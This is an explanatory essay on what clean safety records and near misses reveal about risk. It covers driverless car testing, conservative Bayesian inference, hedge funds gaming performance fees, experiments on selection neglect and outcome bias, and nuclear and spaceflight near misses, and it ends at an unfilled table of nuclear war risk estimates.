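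In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini say that faster computers have made very long simulated tests possible. But as the number of tests grows, other doubts start to dominate, such as whether the simulation is faithful and whether the testers can recognise a wrong answer. They also reject the fixed numerical limits that other writers had attributed to them, because what testing can show depends on the system and on how much testing people can afford.

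### Driverless cars

For driverless cars the target is less extreme, since human drivers kill people fairly often. The United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how many miles driverless cars would have to drive to show that they are safer than human drivers.

Dividing 3 by the human death rate gives 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far. But even a good fleet will eventually have a fatal crash, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distances needed to estimate a rate to within 20% and to have an 80% chance of detecting that a fleet is 20% safer than human drivers.

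| Miles needed, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| To show, with no failures, a rate no worse than the human one | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| To estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| To show a 20% improvement on human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Google's self-driving test fleet had covered about 1.3 million miles by 2015, with 11 crashes and no deaths. The absence of deaths ruled out only a death rate more than about 200 times that of human drivers.

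Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, has since reported 127 million miles with no human driver by the end of September 2025. It estimated that its cars had about 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. That is strong evidence about injuries, though the comparison is the company's own. Even a record with no deaths would not settle whether the cars are also less deadly than human drivers, because at the 2013 human rate there would be about a one-in-four chance of driving that far without a death.

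In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Jones (2025) calls it silly to say that driving the 8.8 billion miles would take 400 years, because that figure assumes only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour on 250 days a year, they would cover that distance in 14 years. At that rate they would pass 275 million miles in about five months. Jones is right that the obstacle is temporary, but his cars would be on public roads while the evidence accumulated. Kalra and Paddock asked what developers could show before selling any cars, and recommended pilot schemes and rules that change as evidence comes in.

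### Conservative Bayesian inference

In a message that Jones quotes, Strigini defends the RAND calculation as a check on optimistic claims but objects that it is based only on mileage. Everyone who builds a driverless car takes precautions, and these give some confidence in the car before it drives its first mile. He thinks the useful question is how much safe driving adds to that confidence.

Answering it requires a prior, and few people can honestly specify a full one. An engineer may be 90% sure that a system's failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000 trials, but have no idea how to distribute that 90% across the rates below that limit, or the other 10% across the rates above it. In conservative Bayesian inference, the engineer states only the beliefs they can defend. The analyst then uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the least favourable posterior.

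Say the engineer wants to show that the hazard is at most 1 in 100. The least favourable prior puts the whole 90% at exactly 1 in 1,000, the highest hazard that the stated belief allows. It puts the other 10% just above 1 in 100, where the system fails the requirement but is most likely to produce a clean record anyway. After *n* clean trials, the probability that the system meets the requirement is at least

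0.9 × 0.999ⁿ / (0.9 × 0.999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.99ⁿ)

This comes to 92% after 24 clean trials, 96% after 100 and 99% after 300. An engineer who starts at 50% instead of 90% is at only 71% after 100 clean trials and needs more than 300 to reach 95%.

If the engineer's prior belief is about the requirement itself, clean trials may add nothing. Being 90% sure that the hazard is at most 1 in 100, and specifying nothing else, is consistent with a 90% chance that it is exactly 1 in 100 and a 10% chance that it is slightly above. Clean trials can't distinguish between two hazards that are almost equal, so the guaranteed confidence stays at 90% however long the record gets.

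Assuming a worse hazard can also make the method's conclusion less cautious. For example, an engineer trying to be safe might assign the doubtful 10% to a hazard of 50% per trial. But ten clean trials practically eliminate a hazard that large, leaving the engineer almost certain that the system is safe. The dangerous possibility is a system just bad enough to fail the requirement but good enough to pass most tests. Zhao, Salako and colleagues applied the method to driverless cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) and warn that naive attempts at conservatism can produce overconfidence. They also find that prior knowledge can help a great deal when a car's design justifies strong expectations of safety before it goes on the road.

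The method's weak point is the starting belief. Strigini remarks that confidence after a period of safe operation still depends heavily on the confidence held beforehand, and the method doesn't prevent a manager from choosing a starting belief of 99.999%.

### When the hazard changes

All these calculations assume that every trial carried the same hazard. Strigini concedes that this assumption is normally wrong for cars, whose software, surroundings and use all change. Butler and Finelli add in a footnote that a changing failure rate makes their problem even harder, because testers must measure the rate separately for each moment of interest.

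A shipping company may have completed ten clean voyages, nine in summer and the latest in midwinter. To judge the danger of a midwinter voyage, the owner has only one trial. At 95% confidence, one clean trial rules out only loss rates above 95%. The nine summer voyages may show that the crew is competent, but they don't show how often ships are lost on the winter route.

The loss of evidence is almost as bad when danger rises gradually. If the hazard doubles with every voyage, most of the total danger lies in the last two or three. Ten clean voyages then rule out only a current hazard above about 86%, compared with 26% if the hazard had been constant. An actor who keeps taking slightly larger risks can build a long clean record that provides very little evidence about the risk it is taking now. AI developers are in a similar position if each new model is more capable of causing harm than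 the last.

The Shuttle's engines, for example, had flown at up to 104% of their rated power, but NASA planned to use 109% to carry heavier loads. According to Feynman, engineers judged from data on the material that turbine blades would crack in about half the time at the higher power, so when assessing that danger they counted each second at the old setting as half a second at the new one. The correction is sensible if the factor of two is right, but Feynman noted that nobody had studied its uncertainty.

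Hazards can also fall, as the engines' failures did, and then an old record may make an actor look more dangerous than it is. To use old trials, an observer has to know how the earlier conditions compare with the present ones, and the record doesn't contain that information.

### Making a clean record out of tail risk

The actors so far took their risks and survived. An actor can also design a strategy that produces a clean record, by collecting small, regular gains in exchange for taking on a tail risk.

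In *Risk Management for Hedge Funds* (2001), the economist Andrew Lo described a hypothetical fund of this kind, which he called Capital Decimation Partners. Its strategy is simple enough for anyone to follow. The fund sells put options on an index of American shares. These contracts pay the buyer if the index falls below a set level, so the fund is in effect selling insurance against a crash. It keeps the premiums in ordinary months but suffers huge losses in a bad enough one.

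Lo calculated that from 1992 to 1999 the fund would have lost money in only 6 of 96 months, compared with 36 for the index, and earned a total return of about 2,700%, compared with 367%. The strategy requires no forecasting ability, though an investor could easily mistake these results for brilliant management. The market did not fall far enough in those years to wipe the fund out. By the rule of three, 96 months without a ruinous crash exclude only a monthly risk of ruin above about 3%, so the record is compatible with ruin every three years or so.

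Dean Foster and Peyton Young worked out the general case in *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* (2010). A manager with no skill who wants to appear to beat a safe investment by 4% a year can put the clients' money in that investment and sell a bet, using the investment as collateral. The fund ends the year with 1.04 times what the safe investment alone would have produced if the bet goes well, and with nothing if it goes badly. At fair odds the average must equal the safe return, so the chance of a good year is 1/1.04, or about 96%.

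The chance that an imitator can fake an annual excess return of *a* for *T* years is (1+*a*)^−*T*. At 4% for ten years, that is 1.04^−10, or 68%. About two in three imitators will therefore still look skilled after a decade and will have collected performance fees throughout, while the rest will have lost all their clients' money.

If one manager in ten can really earn the extra 4% every year and the other nine are imitators, a manager with ten good years has about a 14% chance of being skilled, up from 10%. Even an investor who picked this manager in advance would have learned very little. An imitator runs a hazard of about 3.8% a year, so the investor would have to wait about 76 years for an imitator's chance of lasting to fall to 5%, which is the rule of three again.

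A modest, steady excess return is more suspicious than a large one because it is easier to fake. At an excess return of 10% a year, only 39% of imitators last ten years.

Investors might try to deter imitators by delaying managers' bonuses or taking them back after a loss. Foster and Young show that neither is enough, and that no payment scheme based only on past returns can separate skilled managers from unskilled ones. Seeing what the manager holds would help, because an investor who reads the fund's contracts can find the bet in its first year, before it loses money.

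## Whether people correct for failures they cannot see

A shipowner who reads one magazine profile of a successful company that sails in winter should learn nothing from it about the danger of winter sailing. In experiments on similar problems, most people treat what they see as a fair sample. A minority correct for what is missing without help, and how many do so depends a good deal on how hard the correction is.

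### Copying whoever did best

Finding the hidden gamble in a fund protects an investor only if it counts against the manager, and people often copy successful gamblers instead.

In *Imitation and luck*, Offerman and Schotter (2009) ran two experiments in which people made a risky decision after observing others who had already faced it. Luck affected everyone's results, and Offerman and Schotter ranked the earlier participants by success. Imitating the best performer was not optimal in any of the tasks, but it closely matched what people did. Participants who saw others' results also appeared more willing to take risks than those who did not.

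Apesteguia, Oechssler and Weidenholzer (2018), in *Copy trading*, studied a commercial form of this. On copy-trading platforms such as eToro, a user picks a trader from a ranking and the site automatically repeats that trader's deals. In the experiment, participants chose one of four assets, two of which could crash. They knew the odds and could simulate how each asset tended to behave. When they chose again, one group simply repeated the task. A second first saw the earlier choices and profits of everyone in the first group, ranked from highest profit to lowest. A third saw the same list and could also copy someone on it.

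Seeing the list led people to choose riskier assets, and the option to copy increased this effect. In the third group, 35% copied someone, and the vast majority of them chose someone who had held the riskiest asset. The most risk-averse participants were the most likely to copy.

Taking more risk is not a mistake in itself, since the participants might have been too timid the first time. But they already knew the odds, so they could learn little about the assets from the list. Apesteguia and colleagues had also measured each person's attitude to risk beforehand, and the new choices were worse by that measure.

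Everyone who had lost money was on this list, near the bottom, so the error is not survivorship bias in the strict sense. Even with a complete harbour register, the shipowner might still copy the company at the top. Users of real platforms also concentrate on the top traders. On the four platforms that Apesteguia and colleagues examined, the leading 5% of copied traders accounted for between 61% and 93% of all copying. They also cite a 2014 study by Liu and colleagues in which copied trades made a profit more often than ordinary trades but lost more when they went wrong, as one would expect if some of the popular traders were risking rare but large losses.

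### Forgetting what is missing

Companies that run many mutual funds tend to advertise the ones with the best records. A reader of such an advertisement ought to wonder how many other funds the company has. Jonathan Koehler and Molly Mercer tested whether people do in *Selection Neglect in Mutual Fund Advertisements* (2009). Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2023) report in *Everyday econometricians* that Koehler and Mercer found neither novices nor experts allowed for the selection.

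A reader can make this mistake by realising that funds are missing but not knowing how to adjust for them, or by never thinking of them at all. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, designed a task that helps to distinguish the two.

A computer draws six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and the participant estimates their average. The participant sees one number and guesses whether the average is above or below 100. The computer then reveals all the remaining numbers on the same side of 100 as the guess. It adds numbers from the other side only if it would otherwise reveal fewer than three. Participants know these rules and have to pass a test on them.

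In one round the first number was 150, so nearly everyone guessed high and then saw 110, 150 and 110. Both missing numbers must be below 100, where the average draw is 70. The right estimate is therefore (150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70)/6, or 110. Someone who forgets the missing numbers and averages the visible ones gets 130.

Enke gave this task to 74 people in a laboratory in Bonn. A control group of 38 others also saw a 70 or a 130 in place of each missing number. In this round, the control group's mean estimate was 109.8 and the main group's was 119.4. On a scale where 0 is the correct estimate and 1 is complete neglect of the missing numbers, the main group averaged about 0.5 over eight rounds.

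That average combines very different responses, and hardly anyone made a steady partial correction. Across three versions of the task with 224 participants, about a third were roughly correct and 51 ignored the missing numbers completely. Just over half answered consistently enough for their method to be identified, and 87% of these either used the correct method or ignored the missing numbers completely.

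Most participants knew enough to correct for the hidden numbers. When Enke asked directly for the average of numbers known to be above 100, or below it, almost 80% answered correctly. In another version, the computer hid numbers at random, so participants only had to remember that a hidden number averages 100. They neglected the hidden numbers just as much. Many people evidently never thought about the missing numbers, whether they were hidden selectively or at random.

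### How optimism can sustain itself

In Enke's task a computer decides what people see, whereas in a market, earlier investors' decisions produce the record that later investors learn from. In Philippe Jehiel's 2018 model of this process, neglect of selection can keep a whole population too optimistic, even if nobody overrates their own ability.

Barron and colleagues turned the model into a game with dice. A project has three features, each with a score from 1 to 10, and it succeeds if the scores add up to at least 22. Investing costs €1 and a success pays €3.40, so a project is worth funding if its chance of success is above 29.4%. Each investor sees only one score, and different investors see different features. If the visible score is *s*, the chance of success is (*s*² − *s*)/200, which exceeds 29.4% only when *s* is 9 or 10.

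A naive investor ignores this formula. They look up past projects with the same score on the feature they can see, and take the share that succeeded as their own chance of success. The record includes projects that failed, but leaves out those that earlier investors turned down after seeing a poor score on another feature. A project with a 6 on the visible feature is in the record only because an earlier investor saw a good score on another feature, and the new investor doesn't know whether the project on offer has one.

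Suppose everyone funds projects from a score of 6 upwards.

| Score the investor sees | True chance of success | Success rate in the record |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 20% |
| 6 | 15% | 30% |
| 7 | 21% | 40% |
| 8 | 28% | 50% |
| 9 | 36% | 60% |
| 10 | 45% | 70% |

The record makes a 6 look just worth funding and a 5 not, so naive investors keep funding everything from 6 upwards. On average they expect half of their projects to succeed, but only 29% do, and they make a slight loss overall. This is the equilibrium, because the investors' funding choices produce the record that makes those choices look justified.

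The error can arise even if the first investors are sensible. Suppose the first generation correctly funds only projects in which it sees a 9 or a 10, and each later generation naively reads the record of the one before. In the first generation's record, projects with a 5 on one feature succeeded 35% of the time, because they were funded only when an investor had seen a 9 or a 10 on another feature. The second generation therefore funds everything from 5 upwards. Its record is weaker, so the third generation raises the minimum to 7. The fourth lowers it to 6, where it stays.

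The model also implies that better-informed investors make the problem worse for naive ones, because their successes improve the record without improving the projects a newcomer is offered. The bias disappears in the model if everyone sees the same feature, since nobody then rejects a project for a reason the next investor can't see.

Barron and colleagues tested whether people correct for failures they cannot see, using 192 people in a Berlin laboratory, 48 in each of four conditions. In each of 20 rounds, participants stated the scores at which they would invest, and they saw a growing chart of the other group members' projects. They knew how the dice worked, so they could have ignored the chart.

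| What participants saw | Correct share of scores funded | Share if fully naive | Actual share in last five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All projects, including rejected ones | 20% | 20% | 28% |
| Funded projects, everyone sees the same feature | 20% | 20% | 29% |
| Funded projects, people see different features | 20% | 50% | 36% |
| The same, with a computer player that funds only successes | 20% | 58% | 42% |

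The results fall in the order the model predicts, and a general love of investing would be hard pressed to explain that pattern. Hiding the rejected projects raised investment by only 8 percentage points, whereas complete naivety would have raised it by 30. Participants also invested too much when nothing was hidden, so some of their optimism had another cause.

A second experiment, with about 1,000 people online, examined individual choices. Each person made one set of investment choices, then chose how much to invest in two sets of lotteries with stated odds. One set used the true chances of success, and the other used the chances that a fully naive reader of the record would believe. Comparing the three sets of choices separates a person's beliefs from their taste for risk. Of the 202 people in the main condition, 47% invested exactly as they did in the naive lotteries and more than they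 did in the true ones. Only 3% invested exactly as they did in the true lotteries and less than they did in the naive ones.

Those figures probably overstate the effect of the record, because people who saw no past projects also invested too much. Barron and colleagues therefore lowered the total needed for success from 22 to 17, which brought people without past data closer to the correct choices. Among 100 people who saw the record in this version, 48% still matched the naive lotteries exactly, which is better evidence that the record misled them.

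### Giving credit for luck

Unlike selection neglect, which involves hidden evidence, outcome bias occurs even when observers can see the decision and know the odds. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey gave students short accounts of medical decisions and gambles. In one case, a doctor goes ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and lengthen his life but kills 8% of patients. Students rated the decision more highly if they read that the man had survived than if they read that he had died. When asked, they generally agreed that outcomes should not affect such ratings.

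Judging a decision by its result can be reasonable outside the laboratory. Observers rarely know everything the decision-maker knew, so a bad result can be a sign of a bad decision. Even in the heart case, a student might suspect that the doctor had missed something about the patient.

In Andy Brownback and Michael Kuhn's *Understanding Outcome Bias* (2019), one participant worked on behalf of another, and luck affected the result. The person judging the work could see exactly how much effort the worker had made, but still judged unlucky workers more harshly than lucky ones. Independent third parties were just as biased, so disappointment over lost money can't explain the bias. Observers also expected lucky workers to make more effort next time. When judges could choose whether to learn about the luck, they did not avoid the information.

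Brownback and Kuhn studied effort, not risk-taking. If observers think about risk in the same way, they will conclude that someone whose gamble paid off has good judgement, and will trust that person's next gamble more than the first.

### Hints, feedback and fuller displays

In Enke's experiment, a one-line hint to pay attention to the draws that were not shown cut average neglect from 0.5 among 75 people without the hint to 0.3 among 72 people with it. Easier arithmetic helped by a similar amount. In two versions of the task, every missing low number was 70, and people forgot the 70s more often when the visible high numbers were awkward figures such as 104 and 148 than when they were all 130. Enke thinks the harder arithmetic used up attention that might have gone to asking what was missing.

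Feedback had no measurable effect. People who had completed six tasks, and learned after each one the true answer and what they would have earned, neglected the missing numbers as much as people who had not.

Barron and colleagues found that neither of two prompts helped participants in the three-dice game: leading questions designed to expose the flaw in copying the record, and a second table showing how many projects earlier participants had funded. Reducing the dice from three to two did help, but the average participant still got only about a quarter of the way from the naive choices to the correct ones.

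These results can be reconciled by looking at what each task requires. In Enke's task, the main difficulty is remembering that numbers are missing, because most people who remember can then fill in a 70. With three dice, someone who distrusts the record still has to calculate the right odds, and may fall back on the record because they have no other estimate.

A general warning may also be too weak to correct the bias. One Useful Thing's *When Survivorship Bias meets Superstitious Learning* describes an experiment by George Lifchits and colleagues, who showed people examples of successful company founders and asked them to bet on whether graduates or dropouts do better. The researchers told participants that the examples had been picked to fit one side. Even so, 87% of those who saw successful graduates bet on graduates, compared with 32% of those who saw successful dropouts.

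Showing people the missing cases works better than warning about them, at least in the dice game, where people who saw the rejected projects invested at 28% of scores instead of 36%. The form of the display seems to matter too. Apesteguia and colleagues mention a 2016 experiment by Baghestanian, Gortner and van der Weele in which people who could watch other traders chose less risky portfolios, the opposite of their own result. A ranking by profit draws attention to whoever gambled and won, but Apesteguia and colleagues suggest that the display in the 2016 experiment may have drawn attention to the safer portfolios because it also showed what would have happened under events that did not occur.

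### From the laboratory to firms and governments

The stakes in these experiments were small. Enke's participants earned about €13 for 50 minutes, and the online investors earned about £3.35 for ten minutes. A company deciding whether to copy a bold competitor has far more reason to think carefully.

But carelessness does not seem to explain most of the error. People who took longer over Enke's task did only slightly better. At the rate he estimated, moving someone from complete neglect to the right answer would take about four extra minutes on a task that people typically finished in 48 seconds. Expertise does not reliably prevent the error either, since Koehler and Mercer's experts made the same mistake as the novices. Apesteguia and colleagues also cite a 2017 study by Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel in which rankings led financial professionals who were behind to take more risk.

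Correcting for unseen failures was in one respect easier in these experiments than it is in real life. Participants knew exactly how the computer or the dice produced what they saw, whereas the shipowner doesn't know how many companies tried the winter route or which of them the magazines ignore. When Barron and colleagues withheld the explanation from participants, they invested even more.

A firm or a government, however, can look for the missing cases, which the participants could not do. It can also give someone the job of asking about them, and Enke's hint suggests this could help. It is less certain that colleagues would listen. In an earlier version of his experiment, Enke showed people the estimates of two others who had received the same selected information, and they mostly kept to their own answers.

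The dice game also differs from the situation of Denrell's managers, who learn from a population that has lost its failures, because its record includes failed projects and omits only rejected ones. Barron and colleagues think that people who overlook one kind of selection may overlook the other, though they did not test this, and they regard theirs as the subtler kind. Everyone knows that companies go bankrupt, so managers may remember missing failures more easily than investors remember missing rejections. Koehler and Mercer's advertisements are closer to the managers' case because they leave out poor performers, and investors still overlooked the omission. The experiments therefore give fairly good reason to expect firms and governments to err towards boldness when they study survivors, but the 8-point rise in the dice game cannot be used to estimate the size of that error.

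## What near misses reveal about luck

A shipowner who cannot find the companies that failed may still find captains who nearly lost their ships. A near miss is an event that could have become a catastrophe but did not, so the people involved can still describe it. Such evidence matters most for a hazard like nuclear war, which might leave few people to study it.

The rate of catastrophes depends on how often dangerous events occur and on the chance that one of them goes all the way, which can be called the escalation chance:

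catastrophe rate = near-miss rate × escalation chance

If ships on a route strike a rock on one voyage in five, and one strike in fifty sinks the ship, one voyage in 250 ends in a wreck. This assumes that every wreck begins with a strike. If squalls also sink ships, the true rate is higher.

Near misses are much more common than catastrophes, so an observer can soon measure their rate. It is harder to measure the chance that a near miss escalates into a catastrophe. Suppose a shipowner has records of 100 voyages, with 20 strikes and no wrecks. The strike rate is about 20%, but from 20 harmless strikes the owner can rule out, at 95% confidence, only an escalation chance above about 14%. Multiplying the two gives a wreck rate of up to 2.8%. By the rule of three, the owner could already rule out a rate above 3% from 100 voyages without a wreck, so the strikes add almost no information about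 the wreck rate.

If there are *k* near misses in *n* trials and none escalates, the near-miss rate is *k*/*n* and the upper bound on the chance of escalation is about 3/*k*. Multiplying them gives an upper bound of about 3/*n* on the chance of disaster per trial, whatever *k* is. Counting near misses therefore helps only if the observer has other evidence about how likely they were to escalate, such as the thickness of the hull or the fate of similar ships elsewhere.

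### How engineers estimate the escalation chance

Nuclear regulators get this evidence by dividing the path to disaster into steps, each with its own record. *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) describes a programme that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set up in 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident. Its analysts study precursors, events that could form part of a chain leading to severe damage to a reactor's core. They place each one on an event tree, a diagram that starts with a disturbance and branches according to whether each safety system works or fails.

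Suppose a plant loses its outside power supply and one of its two emergency generators does not start. Analysts take both failures as given and estimate the chance that everything else would have failed too. If the other generator fails one time in 50 when needed, and operators fail to restore power in time on one occasion in ten, the chance of core damage was 1 in 500. Engineers can estimate these failure rates from tests and actual use at many plants, so they do not need a record of many meltdowns to calculate the risk.

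Analysts examined about 19,400 reports covering 1969 to 1979, found 169 precursors and estimated 2.3 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years. Using the same selection criteria for 1980 and 1981, they found 58 precursors but estimated only 0.16 cases per 1,000 reactor-years, about a fourteenth of the earlier rate. Precursors had not become rarer, but each was less likely to escalate, so a count of near misses alone would not have shown the improvement. Sattison attributes it to more reliable systems, extra protection and fewer linked failures.

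A count of near misses can also mislead, because a few of them may carry most of the risk. The *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) lists 74 precursors at American plants between 2015 and 2024. Two of them, both losses of outside power, accounted for about 65% of the total risk. An event can qualify as a precursor with a one-in-a-million chance of core damage, so many precursors come nowhere near a disaster.

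The method needs honest reporting and a good account of the possible accidents. American law requires plants to report failures of safety functions, and resident inspectors would readily notice an omission, so Sattison considers compliance nearly total. Accounting for the possible accidents is harder because failures that look independent may share a cause, as with separately written versions of a program. At Fukushima in 2011, one tsunami knocked out nearly all the emergency generators.

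Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, applies the same reasoning to the Concorde, which had no fatal accidents before July 2000. That month, debris burst a tyre, the tyre ruptured a fuel tank, and the fuel caught fire and brought down the plane. Concorde tyres had failed 10 to 100 times as often as those on slower airliners, and more than 10% of those failures had pierced a fuel tank, so the fleet had often gone through the early steps of this sequence without a fatal accident. Hellman thinks a risk analysis might have led to the planes being grounded in time. He may be right, though he also mentions cracked wings, lost pieces of rudder and 152 engine problems, and an analyst in 1999 would not have known which of these to worry about most.

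### Working safeguards or luck

*Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) discusses how an organisation can take the same near miss as a sign of danger or of safety. Suppose two ships pass a rock in fog and both arrive undamaged. On the first, the lookout sees the rock half a mile ahead, a local pilot knows the channel and the crew has the anchor ready. On the second, nobody sees the rock, and the ship passes it with a few yards to spare. Several more things would have had to go wrong to sink the first ship, whereas a slightly different tide would have sunk the second.

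To tell whether safeguards or luck prevented a catastrophe, an investigator can count the barriers that were still in place and check whether a single fault could have removed them all. The investigator can also ask whether a small change in something nobody controlled would have changed the outcome.

A near miss does not always show how much luck was involved. In 1961 an American bomber carrying two nuclear bombs broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina. Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?* includes the accident among its close calls. Parker Jones, a government engineer who reviewed it in 1969, concluded that three of the four safety mechanisms on one bomb had not worked properly and that a single low-voltage switch had prevented an explosion. The switch did its job, but one success rules out only a failure rate above 95%, so deciding how lucky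 North Carolina was would require evidence about how such switches behave in crashes.

Most people do not examine near misses closely. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to success, a near miss or failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, but differently after a failure. This is outcome bias, because only chance had averted failure in the near miss.

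In further experiments, people who were told about earlier near misses chose riskier options than people who were not. Dillon and Tinsley found that they felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure, so their riskier choices did not come from recalculating the odds. Such a recalculation could have been sensible, because past survival is some evidence that a hazard is low.

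Near misses can also make people more careful. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that the effect depended on how people interpreted the event. In experiments about hazards such as hurricanes and storms that threaten oil rigs, people who saw the event as a disaster that did not occur (a "resilient" near miss) underestimated the danger and took more risk, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened (a "vulnerable" near miss) took more precautions. AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, an article for workplace safety professionals, adds that most people find near misses reassuring until something bad happens.

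Tinsley and colleagues define a near miss as a good outcome that depended on chance, so people in their experiments were wrong to feel reassured by one. But outside the laboratory, a crew that has just seen a well-tested safeguard work may have good reason to feel safer.

### How NASA got used to damaged seals

Each joint in the Space Shuttle's solid rocket boosters had two rubber seals, called O-rings, to hold back hot gas. The gas was not supposed to damage either seal, but after the second flight, in November 1981, engineers found that it had eroded one. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan traces how NASA and its contractor came to accept such damage.

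The engineers ran tests in which a more badly damaged ring still sealed, and concluded that they had a safety margin, with the second ring as a backup. When later flights came back with more erosion, they explained it, recorded it and approved the next launch. Vaughan calls this the *normalization of deviance*, in which people gradually come to treat a departure from the design as normal because it has not led to anything terrible. In her account, the engineers were following official procedures, and the warning signs looked much weaker at the time than they did afterwards.

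Her explanation fits the evidence well, but it does not justify the reasoning that Feynman objected to. The engineers had good evidence that erosion was common but much less evidence about how often it would lead to a burn-through. A flight in April 1985 also landed safely, even though gas had burned through the first ring in one joint and eroded part of the second, which was the last barrier.

The engineers' data also left out flights without seal damage. On the night before Challenger's launch in January 1986, they argued about whether cold weather made the seals more dangerous. They compared flights on which the seals had been damaged, and some of those had taken place in warm weather. Challenger launched in near-freezing weather, and a seal failed. When the Rogers Commission later included the undamaged flights, it found that damage had occurred on only 3 of 20 flights at 66°F or above,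 and on all 4 flights at 63°F or below. Without the undamaged flights, the near misses had given little sign of what was causing the damage.

NASA later made a similar mistake with the insulating foam that fatally damaged Columbia in 2003. Foam had struck the Shuttle on at least seven earlier launches, according to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*, and each time luck had prevented a disaster.

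### Close calls in the Cold War

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to a member of the crew, the captain thought war might already have begun and ordered the torpedo armed, but another officer talked him out of using it. Hellman suggests that, if this is right, the chance of the crew using the torpedo might have been around 25%, since one of the two officers wanted to. That is a guess from a sample of two, based on an account that became public forty years later.

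In November 1979, computers at NORAD, the North American air defence command, falsely showed a large Soviet missile attack. Someone had accidentally loaded an exercise tape into the warning system, according to Simon Beard, a researcher on human extinction. Officers checked with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected no missiles, and the alert ended within minutes.

In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles in flight. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had probably caused the error.

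The 1979 case looks mostly like a success for the safeguards, because the officers had independent sensors to check. The submarine case looks much more like luck. American commanders could take no precautions against a torpedo they did not know about, and the outcome depended on which Soviet officers happened to be aboard. Petrov's case is somewhere in between. He relied on his own judgement, but his superiors and the Soviet ground radars were further checks between his report and a launch.

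In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan describes many other incidents he found in American files. Two days before the submarine incident, a guard at an airfield in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear on the fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised a sabotage alarm. At another airfield, in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the warning into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer drove onto the runway flashing his headlights to stop them. Sagan argues that complicated, closely connected systems will keep producing such incidents, and that extra safeguards can add to them, as the sabotage alarm did. He also thinks that military organisations learn poorly from these events because they have reasons to play them down.

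In *The Unbearable Lightness of Luck* (2017), Benoît Pelopidas counts a case as lucky if people avoided an unwanted nuclear explosion for reasons unrelated to the controls on the weapons, or because those controls failed. For example, an officer might prevent a launch by disobeying orders. Pelopidas argues that officials and scholars who leave luck out of the history become too confident that leaders can manage the next crisis.

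In *On the Brink—Really?* (2017), Bruno Tertrais reviews 37 episodes that other writers have considered dangerous and concludes that human prudence and effective controls can reasonably explain why none led to nuclear use. This is a serious reply, because a system that has passed dozens of varied tests probably works to some extent. Beard partly agrees, finding that calm judgment tends to prevail in both false alarms and deliberate provocations. He still thinks there have been too many incidents for comfort, even if each had only a small chance of escalating.

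Suppose there have been ten independent close calls, each with a 25% chance of leading to nuclear war. The chance of surviving them all is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%. Either the world was very lucky, or 25% is too high. If the figure were 2.5%, the chance of surviving all ten would be about 78%. That is about 14 times as high, so survival is evidence for the lower figure.

That is good evidence that the typical close call was less dangerous than Hellman's figure for the submarine, but much weaker evidence about the submarine itself. If the submarine carried a 25% risk and the other nine close calls carried 2% each, the chance of surviving all ten is about 63%, which would not take extraordinary luck. The close calls also may not have been independent, since several occurred within the same two weeks of 1962, when the same two leaders were trying to avoid a war.

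### Estimates of the annual risk

The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear weapon in August 1949, and no nuclear war has occurred in the 77 years since. By the earlier formula for a clean record, this excludes, at 95% confidence, only a constant annual risk above about 3.8%:

1 − 0.05^(1/77) = 0.038

The world would have about a 46% chance of getting through 77 years without a nuclear war if the risk were 1% a year, and about a 93% chance if it were 0.1%. The record therefore favours the lower figure by only two to one, and it is even weaker evidence if a war would have left no survivors to observe it. The risk has also varied over time. Hellman thinks that the worst month of the Cuban crisis probably accounted for more than 10% of all the risk since 1955.

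Researchers have tried to improve on this by studying how a nuclear war might start. In 2008 Hellman multiplied the rate of events that might set off a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis by the probability of each later step towards war. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) considered only war between the United States and Russia that began with a false alarm. They assumed that false alarms occur at random and used fault trees, which work backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Lundgren (2013), in *What Are the Odds?*, used Bayes's theorem to estimate the combined danger from crises, accidents and conventional wars. He concluded that the expected probability of nuclear war over 66 years had been more than 50%, or just over 1% a year.

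Hellman's newer estimate is deliberately rough. He argues that 10% a year is too high given 66 years without a nuclear war, that 0.1% is too low, and that the answer is therefore around 1%. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), by the Forecasting Research Institute, instead collected forecasts from experts and from superforecasters, people with excellent records of prediction. The median expert gave a 5% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045, and the median superforecaster gave 1%.

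| Estimate | Event | Method | Annual risk |
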